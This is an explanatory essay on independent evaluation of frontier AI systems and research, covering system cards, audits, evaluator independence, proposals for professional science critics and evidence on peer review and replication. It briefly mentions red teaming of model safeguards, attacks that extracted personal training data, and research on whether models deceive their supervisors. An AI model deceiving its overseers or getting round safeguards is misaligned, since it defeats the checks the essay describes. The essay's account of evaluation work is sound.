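# Independent evaluation and criticism of AI research and AI systems

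## What are independent evaluation and outside criticism of AI?

Independent evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is testing or review by people who neither built what they examine nor gain from a favourable result. Outside criticism is broader and less formal. A critic is anyone who assesses other people's work and publishes their reasons, whether or not they run a test.

Independent evaluation and outside criticism apply to both AI research and AI systems. Research includes papers, proofs, datasets, test results and anything else offered as knowledge. Critics of research ask whether its claims are true and whether the evidence supports them. AI systems include chatbots and programs that write and run code by themselves. Evaluators of systems ask what a system can do and whether it is safe enough for a given use.

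Evaluating AI systems differs in practice from evaluating research, because a company can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep most of the facts about it secret, while a published paper doesn't change and its readers can usually see its argument. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) therefore want evaluators to limit each finding to the version and use they tested, and to look again when either changes. Whether a system is safe enough also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which no measurement can settle. The two kinds of evaluation overlap when a company publishes test results for its own model, because those results are a knowledge claim about a system that people will use.

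### How a frontier model reaches the public

Most of the debate about outside evaluation of AI systems concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to models no more than a year behind the best. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

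A frontier model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. The developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection of writing and code, adjusting the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. Further training rewards answers that people, automatic checks or other models rate highly. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Developers usually also add safeguards outside the model, such as filters that scan for requests about weapons.

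Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do. They test it during and after training, and some let outsiders test it before release. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes a three-tier pilot routine in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of roughly its first year. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, the institute's staff spend one or two weeks testing by hand, and in serious cases domain experts spend several more weeks.

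When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card describing the model's properties, the tests run on it and the risks they revealed. System cards often cite outside evaluators, but the developer writes the card and chooses what to include.

### One claim, examined six ways

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "our model refuses 99% of dangerous requests". In this hypothetical example, the developer's staff wrote 1,000 requests for help with crimes such as fraud, hacking and poisoning. They sent each request to the model once and used a second model to sort the replies, which classified 990 of them as refusals.

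The 1,000 requests and the scoring rule together make up a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can compare models. (*Best Practice*, guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, which many people would call a "benchmark".) If the requests were a random sample from some larger population of dangerous requests, the 95% confidence interval around the score would run from about 98.2% to 99.5%. With only 100 requests and 99 refusals, it would run from about 94.6% to 99.8%.

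But the staff made up the requests instead of drawing a random sample. So the interval accounts for sampling error but not for a larger doubt about what testers call construct validity, which is whether the test measures what people care about. The network's guidance also warns of contamination. A model whose training data included the benchmark's questions, or even their format, may score higher than it would on new questions.

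Now suppose the developer submits the result as a paper for peer review. An editor or conference chair sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the field, who advise on whether to publish it. A good reviewer would ask where the requests came from and whether a person had checked the sorting. She would also ask how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Reviewers judge the manuscript, mostly without testing the model themselves. At many journals, only the editor and the authors see the reviewers' reports. Developers generally post system cards online without peer review.

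A critic doesn't need an editor's invitation and can start years after publication. Suppose a security researcher reads the 1,000 requests, notices that 700 of them are blunt questions that no serious poisoner or fraudster would type, and publishes this objection with examples. She has shown that the developer set an easier test than readers supposed, although she has not run the model or shown that the 99% is wrong.

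Replication means repeating a study to see whether the result comes back. Another team might send the same 1,000 requests to the same version of the model. If it counts 930 refusals and the developer reported a different number, something in the original procedure needs explaining. The developer may have tested with a filter that customers do not get. The team might instead write 1,000 new requests to find out whether the result holds beyond the original wording.

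Either way, the team needs details that a headline percentage leaves out. The network's guidance tells evaluators to keep complete logs and to record the model version, the code and every relevant setting. The team also needs to know what kind of user a test represents. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), notes that some tests imitate a typical user and others a specialist or a malicious one.

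Evaluation is the widest of these terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, so a benchmark is one tool among several. An evaluator more concerned with danger than with benchmark scores would start from a specific harm and ask whether the model could give useful help to a person determined to cause it. The AI Security Institute's methods include red teaming, in which experts attack the model's safeguards as an adversary would, and uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using other tools, such as internet search.

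A model that refuses 99% of requests can still fail against most persistent attackers. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal and a developer may close the account.

Finally, in an audit, a qualified outsider checks a stated claim, or compliance with a stated standard, and reports a conclusion. An auditor of the 99% claim would ask for the logs, confirm that staff had tested the version on sale, look for bad runs that the company had left out, and interview the people who did the work. The auditor might conclude that the figure is accurate for one version on one date.

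A claim can pass that check and still be trivial. Brundage and colleagues concede that confirming trivial claims has limited value, so they want auditors to apply outside standards too, such as laws and the industry's best practice. If such a standard required the model to withstand a skilled attacker for a week, the developer could fail the audit even though its 99% figure was accurate.

Independent evaluation and outside criticism do not certify that an AI system is safe. The AI Security Institute called independent evaluations a snapshot and thought the science was too young for them to certify anything. There has been some progress since, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, and judged the top two not yet feasible.

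### Inside, outside and independent

First-party evaluation is a developer's testing of its own model, and third-party evaluation is testing by an outside body. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, includes a category in between, second-party evaluation, which is done by outsiders under contract to the developer. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" more loosely and include auditors paid by the company they audit. In this looser usage, a third-party evaluator is outside the company but may not be independent of it.

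The case for having both company staff and outsiders evaluate a model is that staff know more about it, while outsiders can be more credible. Brundage and colleagues note that staff can see nearly everything about a model but have an interest in what the evaluation finds. Outsiders may have no such interest, but they often cannot see enough to assess the risk.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that year at which Rumman Chowdhury of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence objected to the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists three purposes for third-party assessment: to confirm a company's results, to add methods independent of the company's own, and to supply expertise the company lacks.

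An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

Money is the most familiar of these. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR, a non-profit evaluator, has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). The same article describes personal ties and job moves between METR and the companies, so refusing their money does not remove every conflict of interest.

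The choice of questions matters as much. Also in September 2026, OpenAI published four areas that it wants outside assessors to test, as reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a list can help an evaluator choose useful tests, because the developer knows where its model is weak. But an evaluator who may test nothing else relies on the developer's view of what is dangerous.

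Access covers what the evaluator can see and for how long. It ranges from typing questions into the public product to inspecting the model's weights. A developer that can withdraw access after an unwelcome finding has leverage over the evaluator, even if it never withdraws access.

The last part is the right to publish. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out. A short delay protects users until a vulnerability is fixed, whereas a veto would let the company suppress the finding. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic committed that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

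In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) add that the evaluator must be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue doing so. Their main example is a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing.

Adan and colleagues examined that network's three published exercises and twelve African evaluation projects. They found that evaluators who designed tests but did not control the computers, funds and model access behind them had at most partial independence. The evidence is a small set of published documents. These contain no record of Kenya running the models, but it may still have been able to do so.

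### Who the evaluators are

Independent research organisations do much of the best-known work. METR tests how well frontier models can carry out long tasks on their own, and over the past year it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Apollo Research focuses on whether models deceive the people who use and supervise them.

Governments have their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Government testers can bring in national-security expertise that private groups mostly lack, for example on biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by these two bodies found safety problems, which developers addressed before release.

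Commercial firms are newer to evaluating frontier AI systems, though contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead a team that works inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Legislation may also create demand, since Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

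Finally, academics, security researchers and hobbyists test systems on their own initiative. They far outnumber the staff of any developer, and they can react within hours when a new problem appears. They also work with the fewest rules. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop about attacks that made models disclose personal information from their training data. He said that ordinary software security has settled procedures for whom to tell about a weakness and when, but that his own procedure for AI models was to write a paper and post it online. If other companies had built a flawed model into their products, it was unclear which of them he should warn.

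## Does science need professional critics?

Most people who criticise science are researchers who referee manuscripts and dispute rivals' papers between their own experiments. Hardly anyone has a job whose main duty is to judge other people's findings. Since the 1970s, several writers have argued that some people should have such a job. They had quite different jobs in mind, so a good argument for one may not support another.

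### What the critics would do

In *Science Needs Critics*, a column from the late 1980s, Eugene Garfield recalled predicting about ten years earlier that reviewing would become a full-time scientific career. Many people with science doctorates could not find suitable work, good reviews were scarce, and busy research administrators had time to read only reviews and abstracts. The reviewer he described would know a field well enough to summarise specialists' work. She would also know information science, including co-citation analysis, which maps a field by counting how often later papers cite the same pair of earlier papers.

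Garfield's reviewer would write mainly for people inside research, but the British science writer Maurice Goldsmith wanted a critic who would address the public. Rae Goodell reviewed his book *The Science Critic* (1987) in *Sound Science for the Masses*. She writes that Goldsmith found journalists gratuitously negative about science and scientists defensively optimistic about it, and that he thought a trained critic with detached judgement would correct both.

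The political scientist Langdon Winner also took his model from the arts. Literary critics connect writers with their audience by examining texts and helping readers appreciate them. In *Why science thrives on criticism*, Robert Crease reports Winner's complaint that nobody does this for science, partly because scientists suspect anyone who tries of being against science. In his best-known piece of criticism, Winner wrote that the builder of the low bridges over a Long Island parkway meant to keep out buses that would have carried poorer people to the beach. Such criticism evidently needs scrutiny too, since in 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story, arguing in part that the law already kept buses off such parkways.

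The philosopher Don Ihde thought the critic should be a very well-informed amateur, in the old sense of someone who loves the subject, but "not the total insider", because people are bad at criticising themselves. His own criticism examines how instruments change what we perceive. A dentist can feel cracks in a tooth more easily with a pick than with a bare finger, but no longer notices the tooth's temperature.

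Winner and Ihde both ask what science and technology do to society. Crease, a philosopher and historian of science, proposed a critic who would instead study society within science. This critic would examine how scientists compete, celebrate discoveries and dedicate new machines, and how these practices differ from what other people do.

Apart from Garfield's, these proposals are mostly about what science means and what it is for. One of Ihde's own examples concerns a separate question, whether a particular result is true. During the 1991 Gulf War, television news showed American Patriot missiles apparently destroying incoming missiles, with claimed success rates of up to 95%. Theodore Postol, a ballistics expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), enlarged and enhanced the footage and concluded that there might not have been a single verifiable hit. The official figure later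 fell to about 24%. The manufacturer, Raytheon, first implied that Postol had doctored the tapes, then said only that video was too coarse to support his conclusion, according to the extracts from Ihde's essay in The Frailest Thing's *Don Ihde on Technology’s Resistance to Criticism* (2012).

Postol was asking whether a claim was true, while a critic like Winner would ask who gains from missile defence and whether a country should want it. The answers bear on each other, since almost no one would think a shield that hits nothing is worth buying, but the two kinds of question require different work. Postol had to know how missiles move and what a video frame can show, and further measurements could have proved him wrong. Ihde's amateur could contribute very little to that argument, but a good deal to the one about what missile defence is for, which no measurement will settle. Postol was independent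 of Raytheon and an expert in ballistics, and checking results probably most often needs people with that combination.

### A city without critics

The literary scholar George Steiner once imagined a city that supports its artists and bans nearly all talk about art. The city would allow explanatory and historical notes, but not reviews or interpretation. Steiner knew that no such city could exist, but he longed for it because he thought the mass of commentary was smothering creative work.

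Crease applies Steiner's thought experiment to science. He imagines a city without popularisers, academics who study science (himself included) or activists such as Greenpeace, leaving only scientists and the people who use their results. He suspects that many scientists would enjoy living there. But he replies to Steiner that the creative city can't be separated from the one around it, which supports it and whose residents may come to see its work as remote and threatening. Critics can explain the value of each city to the residents of the other, so science thrives on having them.

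Crease is right that science depends on public support, but critics aren't necessarily the people to win it. Popularisers might do that better, and an honest critic will sometimes tell the public that a project isn't worth the money. The scientists in his imagined city can also still criticise one another, referee papers and repeat experiments, so we can learn little from the thought experiment about whether checking results needs a profession of its own.

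### Scientists as one another's critics

Many scientists would say they already have enough critics. The writer Philip Ball began a newspaper column meant to treat science as an arts critic treats art, and he opened it by saying that scientists don't like this kind of judgement. An ecologist in Sheffield, blogging as sheffieldmeme, replied in *Science and criticism, good and bad* that scientists spend a good part of their working lives criticising colleagues and responding to their criticism. Referees argue about a result's novelty and significance as well as its correctness.

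In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that individual scientists may be as stubborn and partisan as anyone else, and that objectivity comes from their "friendly-hostile" cooperation, in which each has a reason to look for the mistakes that others missed in their own work. He imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers that happen to agree with the best science of the day. Popper denied that this would be science, because only Crusoe could check his results and correct his prejudices.

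In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton listed organised scepticism among the norms of science. This norm requires scientists to suspend judgement until the evidence is in, and then to examine a claim by detached logical and empirical standards, even if other institutions would prefer them to respect it. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because scientists police one another's work closely, and he saw no good evidence that they were unusually honest.

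Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, explained how such policing could work when nobody understands more than a small part of science. In "The Republic of Science" (1962), he observed that each scientist can judge work close to their own. A physicist can assess some chemistry, a chemist can assess some biology, and together these overlaps cover all of science. Common standards can then spread between fields without anyone having authority over the rest. If Polanyi was right, it is doubtful that anyone could be a good general critic of science, because they would be competent to judge very little of what they covered.

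Popper, Merton and Polanyi described how rivals could keep one another honest, but they did not measure how often this happens. In psychology, at least, much of the checking is not done by rivals. Romero's *Who Should Do Replication Labor?* cites a 2012 survey in which 52.9% of replications of published studies were done by the original team or one that overlapped with it. These replications also succeeded more often than those by other teams.

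In 1957, Merton described what philosophers now call the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the prestige and later arrivals get little or none. The rule encourages scientists to spread out over different problems, but Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that it also systematically discourages them from repeating one another's work. Organised scepticism takes time, which the priority rule doesn't reward.

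### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino asked what a scientific community must be like for mutual criticism to work. She was especially concerned with background assumptions, which are hard to notice when everyone around you shares them. She set out four conditions in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and restated them with some changes in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). A profession of critics would help meet some of these conditions much more than others.

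Criticism needs public venues where the community takes it about as seriously as original research. Professional critics would probably help most here, because they would have time to write and a strong interest in pressing journals for space.

Science also needs uptake of criticism, which means that people answer it and over time change their beliefs because of it. Hiring critics doesn't ensure this. An author who can ignore a rival's letter can also ignore a professional critic's, perhaps more easily, because the rival may be refereeing her next grant application. On its own, a profession of critics could at most keep asking for replies and keep a public record of who had replied.

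Critics and the researchers they criticize must share some standards, because the complaint that an experiment is too small persuades only people who roughly agree on how large it should be. Professional critics would have good reason to write such standards down. They might also apply one field's rules to another field where those rules don't fit. For example, advice to recruit more participants is sensible for an online survey but nearly useless to someone who studies patients with a rare condition.

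Longino's remaining condition is tempered equality of intellectual authority. Qualified people should get a hearing whatever their rank, and nobody should win an argument through money or power. The equality is "tempered" because expertise still counts. A secure post would protect critics who now take risks. Ihde cites a 1996 report in *Science* that more than two thirds of scientific whistle-blowers suffered for speaking out, with consequences from ostracism to losing their jobs. He adds that MIT, which received large sums from Raytheon each year, tried to avoid Postol's dispute. But scientists might come to see criticism as the professionals' job and stop listening to anyone else. Critics with the same doctoral training as other scientists would also share many of the assumptions that Longino wants criticism to expose.

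### Romero's case for specialists

Felipe Romero's *The Division of Replication Labor* (2020) gives the most developed argument that checking results should be a separate career. He worked out the details in *Who Should Do Replication Labor?*, mainly for laboratory experiments in social and cognitive psychology. He starts from the fact that a single experiment can mislead for reasons other than chance. Questionable analyses, unconscious bias and occasionally fraud can all distort a result, and a larger sample removes none of them. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. The experimenters had timed the walks by hand. Two later teams used infrared sensors and did not find the effect. Romero allows that something else may explain the difference, but the later teams had at least removed one way the experimenters' hopes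 could affect the data.

So someone who doesn't care how the result comes out should repeat the study. Romero calls this outcome independence. One repetition is seldom enough, because the original team and the replicators can each question the other's competence or motives. Several coordinated attempts are harder to dismiss, so he also wants replication to be systematic. Finally, it must be sustainable, meaning that people can build careers on it. Giving replications more room in journals won't achieve this by itself, since hiring committees would still prefer candidates with discoveries.

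Romero then applies these three tests to five ways of organising the work. His verdicts are roughly as follows.

| Who repeats the study | Indifferent to the result? | Systematic? | Sustainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original researchers, before they publish | No | Yes | Yes, if journals insist |
| Researchers who want to build on the finding | Partly, since they hope it holds | Partly, since failures tend to stay unpublished | Yes, if journals insist |
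| Students on methods courses | Yes, if their own research doesn't depend on it | Partly, since someone must pool the results | Yes, if every doctoral programme requires it |
| Groups of laboratories acting together | Only with safeguards against self-selection | Yes | No, since many people share little credit |
| Specialist "confirmation researchers" | Yes | Yes, if they work in groups | Yes |

Daryl Bem's work on precognition shows the problem with leaving replication to the original researcher. His 2011 article reported nine experiments supporting the idea that people can sense the future, but few colleagues were convinced. Groups of laboratories do much better. In one project, 36 laboratories confirmed that an arbitrary number can sway people's estimates but failed to confirm two other well-known effects, and the researchers behind those two effects accepted the results calmly. But the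 report had 51 authors, and Romero expects enthusiasm for such projects to fade once they are no longer new.

Romero finds fault with the other four proposals and suggests splitting the scientific community instead. Discovery researchers would work much as they do now. A smaller group of confirmation researchers would repeat studies, reanalyse data, combine results across studies and criticise theories. They would hold university posts with the same pay and security as other professors. Promotion committees would judge them on the quality of their checks and on whether they had chosen influential or socially important findings that nobody had tested well, but not on whether those findings held up. Funders would set aside part of their budget for this work every year. The Dutch research council took a step in that direction in 2016 with a three-year, €3 million replication programme, but Romero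 wants the funding to be permanent.

Checking is easy to neglect if nobody is responsible for it, but it doesn't quite follow that the responsible people must do nothing else. Romero concedes that an improved version of the multi-laboratory scheme would look much like hybrid posts, in which researchers split their time between discovery and confirmation. He prefers pure posts because hybrid ones bring back the conflicting rewards. When he wrote, no university had created a confirmation track for professors, so his case for pure posts rested on theory.

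One objection is that specialists would lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experimenters have but can't fully write down. When the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s, he found that none had succeeded from written accounts alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one. A confirmation researcher who moves from topic to topic might miss a real effect through lack of skill. Romero reports the usual reply, that science can't advance if a finding depends on a skill nobody can pass on. That seems fair for a psychology experiment meant to show something about people in general, but less fair for a new laboratory technique, which may be real and still take years to spread.

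Romero wants confirmation researchers to know the area well but preferably have no employment or training ties to the original authors. A small field may have no such person.

Low status is a harder problem. Many scientists regard replication as work for less able colleagues, and Romero worries that his specialists could end up like America's underpaid adjunct teachers. He proposes equal pay and tenure, and points out that society employs food-safety auditors and software testers without expecting their work to be thrilling. But universities can set salaries more easily than they can get scientists to admire the work.

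Ventura (2022), in *Publish without Bias or Perish without Replications*, uses a mathematical model to study how the two kinds of researcher would fare if they competed for credit. Discovery researchers earn credit *c*<sub>N</sub> per paper and publish at rate *p*<sub>N</sub>. Confirmation researchers earn less per paper, *c*<sub>R</sub>, but publish at a higher rate, *p*<sub>R</sub>. Scientists tend to copy whoever earns the most credit. In the simplest version, the type with the larger product of credit and rate drives out the other. In a more realistic version, researchers of each type also compete among themselves for jobs and funds, so it pays to be rare. Both types then survive, and the share of confirmation researchers settles at

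*c*<sub>R</sub>*p*<sub>R</sub> / (*c*<sub>N</sub>*p*<sub>N</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub>*p*<sub>R</sub>).

In Ventura's model, if a discovery earns twice as much credit as a replication but takes twice as long to publish, half the community does confirmation work. When Ventura lets researchers do both kinds of work, a population of pure specialists can't last. This doesn't refute Romero, because everyone in the model competes for the same credit and he wants to reward confirmation researchers separately. But it suggests that universities would have to enforce that separation firmly. Ventura also found that the share of confirmation researchers could rise without a new profession if journals became more willing to publish negative results.

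People also worry that professional critics would have a motive to find fault. Romero replies that the present system already creates one. A failed replication gets attention mainly when it overturns a famous result, so anyone who attempts a replication today has reason to hope it fails. The specialists he proposes would earn the same either way, whereas a project called ERROR pays reviewers extra for mistakes they find. But even on a flat salary, a critic who confirmed everything for ten years might struggle to justify keeping her post. Commentators have also questioned the practices of people who study and reform science. The article *Questionable Metascience Practices* lists ten of these practices, some of them in how reformers criticise and replicate other people's work.

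### Assigned and sincere dissent

Professional critics would also differ from rivals in being asked to criticise. The Catholic Church created such a post in 1587, the devil's advocate, to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Managers and committees have borrowed the idea, usually by telling one member of a group to oppose whatever the others favour. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this worked as well as real disagreement and tested it in two experiments with colleagues at Berkeley.

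In the first experiment, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, choosing from eight bands, each $75,000 wide except the open-ended top one. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the others always agreed with her. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely favoured a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had told him to play devil's advocate. The sincere and assigned dissenters used identical arguments.

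Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent produced the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases, and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the view they already held.

The follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it helps if the advocate believes what he says. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. In one condition he played a sincere dissenter. In the other three he played a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown to the group, known to be the opposite of his script, or known to match it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had heard the sincere dissenter came up with more and better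 solutions. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ measurably, so even an advocate known to believe his script did worse than a dissenter whom nobody had asked to dissent.

A German experiment had a similar result without using scripts. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups already agreed on the best option, others disagreed, and some used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement curbed this more than devil's advocacy did.

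A devil's advocate may still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that a 1990 review of the research found that people exposed to one made better judgements than people who were not. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth herself recommends a serious version, which involves spending several days writing out the case against a decision and then defending it under questioning. She thinks this is about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter.

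These findings only partly apply to professional critics. Nemeth's experiments measured what people thought of and how many solutions they proposed, not whether they reached the right answer, and each involved one short discussion. A devil's advocate also starts with a conclusion that someone else has chosen, whereas a confirmation researcher starts with a study and may report that it is sound, so her criticism can be as sincere as any rival's. Still, even a devil's advocate who believed what he argued remained less effective when people knew he had been assigned the role. That should worry supporters of a profession, because readers might discount a salaried critic in the same way, especially if she never published a favourable verdict.

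How much a critic's sincerity matters depends on what she is criticising. If she finds that two columns of data have been swapped, the authors can check this whether or not she is sincere. A critic of science's aims has no such proof and can only use argument to get people to reconsider. Judging by the experiments, someone like Winner or Ihde, who took up this kind of criticism without being asked, is better suited to it.

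## How well do researchers find errors in one another's work?

Science has less need for paid critics if unpaid ones already catch most mistakes. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues tested this by putting nine major errors into each of three papers and sending them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On the first paper, the average reviewer reported 2.58 of the nine errors. Reviewers who then received training did little better on the next two papers.

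Journals normally use more than one reviewer. If each had an independent 29% chance of noticing any given error, three of them would together notice about 64% of errors. The real figure is probably lower, because an error that one reviewer finds hard to see is usually hard for the others too.

### Two committees, the same papers

AI researchers publish much of their best work at peer-reviewed conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has twice tested whether its reviewers agree with one another. In 2014, its programme chairs had two separate committees judge the same papers, about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes this experiment. The 2021 chairs ran a similar one, when the conference had 9,122 submissions, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer,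 Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted (includes withdrawals in 2021) | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The chance figure for 2021 assumes that each committee accepted 22.7% of papers at random, in which case they would disagree on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less often than that, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. The committees agreed least on which papers deserved special presentation. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

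Many of the split decisions were close calls. The 2021 chairs showed committee members what the other committee had written and asked what they made of it, but got answers for only 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the member called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the member stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other one had been right. Few of the splits could have arisen because authors replied only to the reviewers who had given them higher scores. This happened with 50 papers, and the conference accepted two of them.

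In some cases one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, and the other missed it. NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, after judging that they had a fatal flaw. A mistake that neither committee noticed would count as agreement in both experiments, so the experiments don't measure how many errors get through review. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

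After correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Seven years after the reviews, the scores of the 414 accepted papers had no measurable relation to their citation counts. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, although citations measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong.

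### More papers, tired reviewers

The two committees disagreed no more often in 2021 than in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. Most AI conferences have become much larger since then. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, about four per paper and four per reviewer, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before.

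ICLR's 2027 meeting will probably exceed 60,000 submissions, which would need about 234,000 reviews at the 2026 rate. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes how the organisers are trying to cope. They now allow each author at most 20 submissions and limit submissions from people who have never published at a major venue. They also ask for one of each paper's authors to serve as a reviewer, but about a fifth of the 2026 submissions came without one.

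Some reviewers evidently have chatbots write their reviews. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) cites an analysis that classed more than 15,000 conference reviews as entirely AI-written. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting such text, made that estimate for ICLR 2026, where it amounts to about a fifth of the reviews. ICML, another large conference, checked more directly by marking the manuscript files. It found that about 1% of all reviews broke a no-AI rule that their writers had explicitly accepted, and it rejected 497 papers as a result, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). The true share is probably higher, since the marks catch only reviewers who give the file to a chatbot and paste in the answer.

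None of this shows that reviewers now miss more errors. The 2021 experiment is a reason not to assume that they do, but it took place before chatbots could write a plausible review. If two committees relied on the same chatbot today, they might agree more often because both missed the same flaws.

### What happens when someone checks a published result

Peer reviewers seldom rerun an analysis. To learn how often that matters, other researchers have checked large samples of published papers by repeating the original analysis on the original data (reproduction), trying other reasonable analyses of the same data (robustness testing), or asking the same question with new data (replication).

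SCORE, a project with 865 researchers and funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency, did all three for social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results. Data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. The researchers tried to reproduce 143 papers and matched the published result precisely for 54% of them and at least approximately for 74%. For papers whose authors had shared both data and code, these figures were 77% and 91%.

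The Institute for Replication, an international network of researchers, chose 110 recent articles from economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports that the institute's teams could reproduce the results about 85% of the time. The sample was deliberately favourable, and most of the journals also employ a data editor who checks that the code runs. Even so, the project's working paper, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, mentions coding errors in about 25% of the studies, excluding trivial ones such as missing software packages.

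Published conclusions are fairly sensitive to choices that another competent analyst might have made differently. In the institute's robustness tests, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. SCORE had at least five analysts work independently on each of 100 papers, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. Most of the rest were inconclusive or showed no effect, and 2% showed the opposite effect.

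Repeating a study with new data is the hardest test of its findings. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that SCORE's replications succeeded for 49.3% of 164 papers (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Earlier projects had similar results. The New York Times (2026) reports success rates of 39% for 100 psychology papers and under half for 50 cancer biology experiments.

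A replication can fail even if nobody made a mistake. The first result may have been a fluke, or the effect may depend on who takes part. SCORE tried to replicate only positive findings, which chance tends to exaggerate, so the effects were likely to shrink somewhat anyway. The success rate also varied with the definition of success, from 28.6% to 74.8% across the thirteen definitions that Tyner and colleagues applied.

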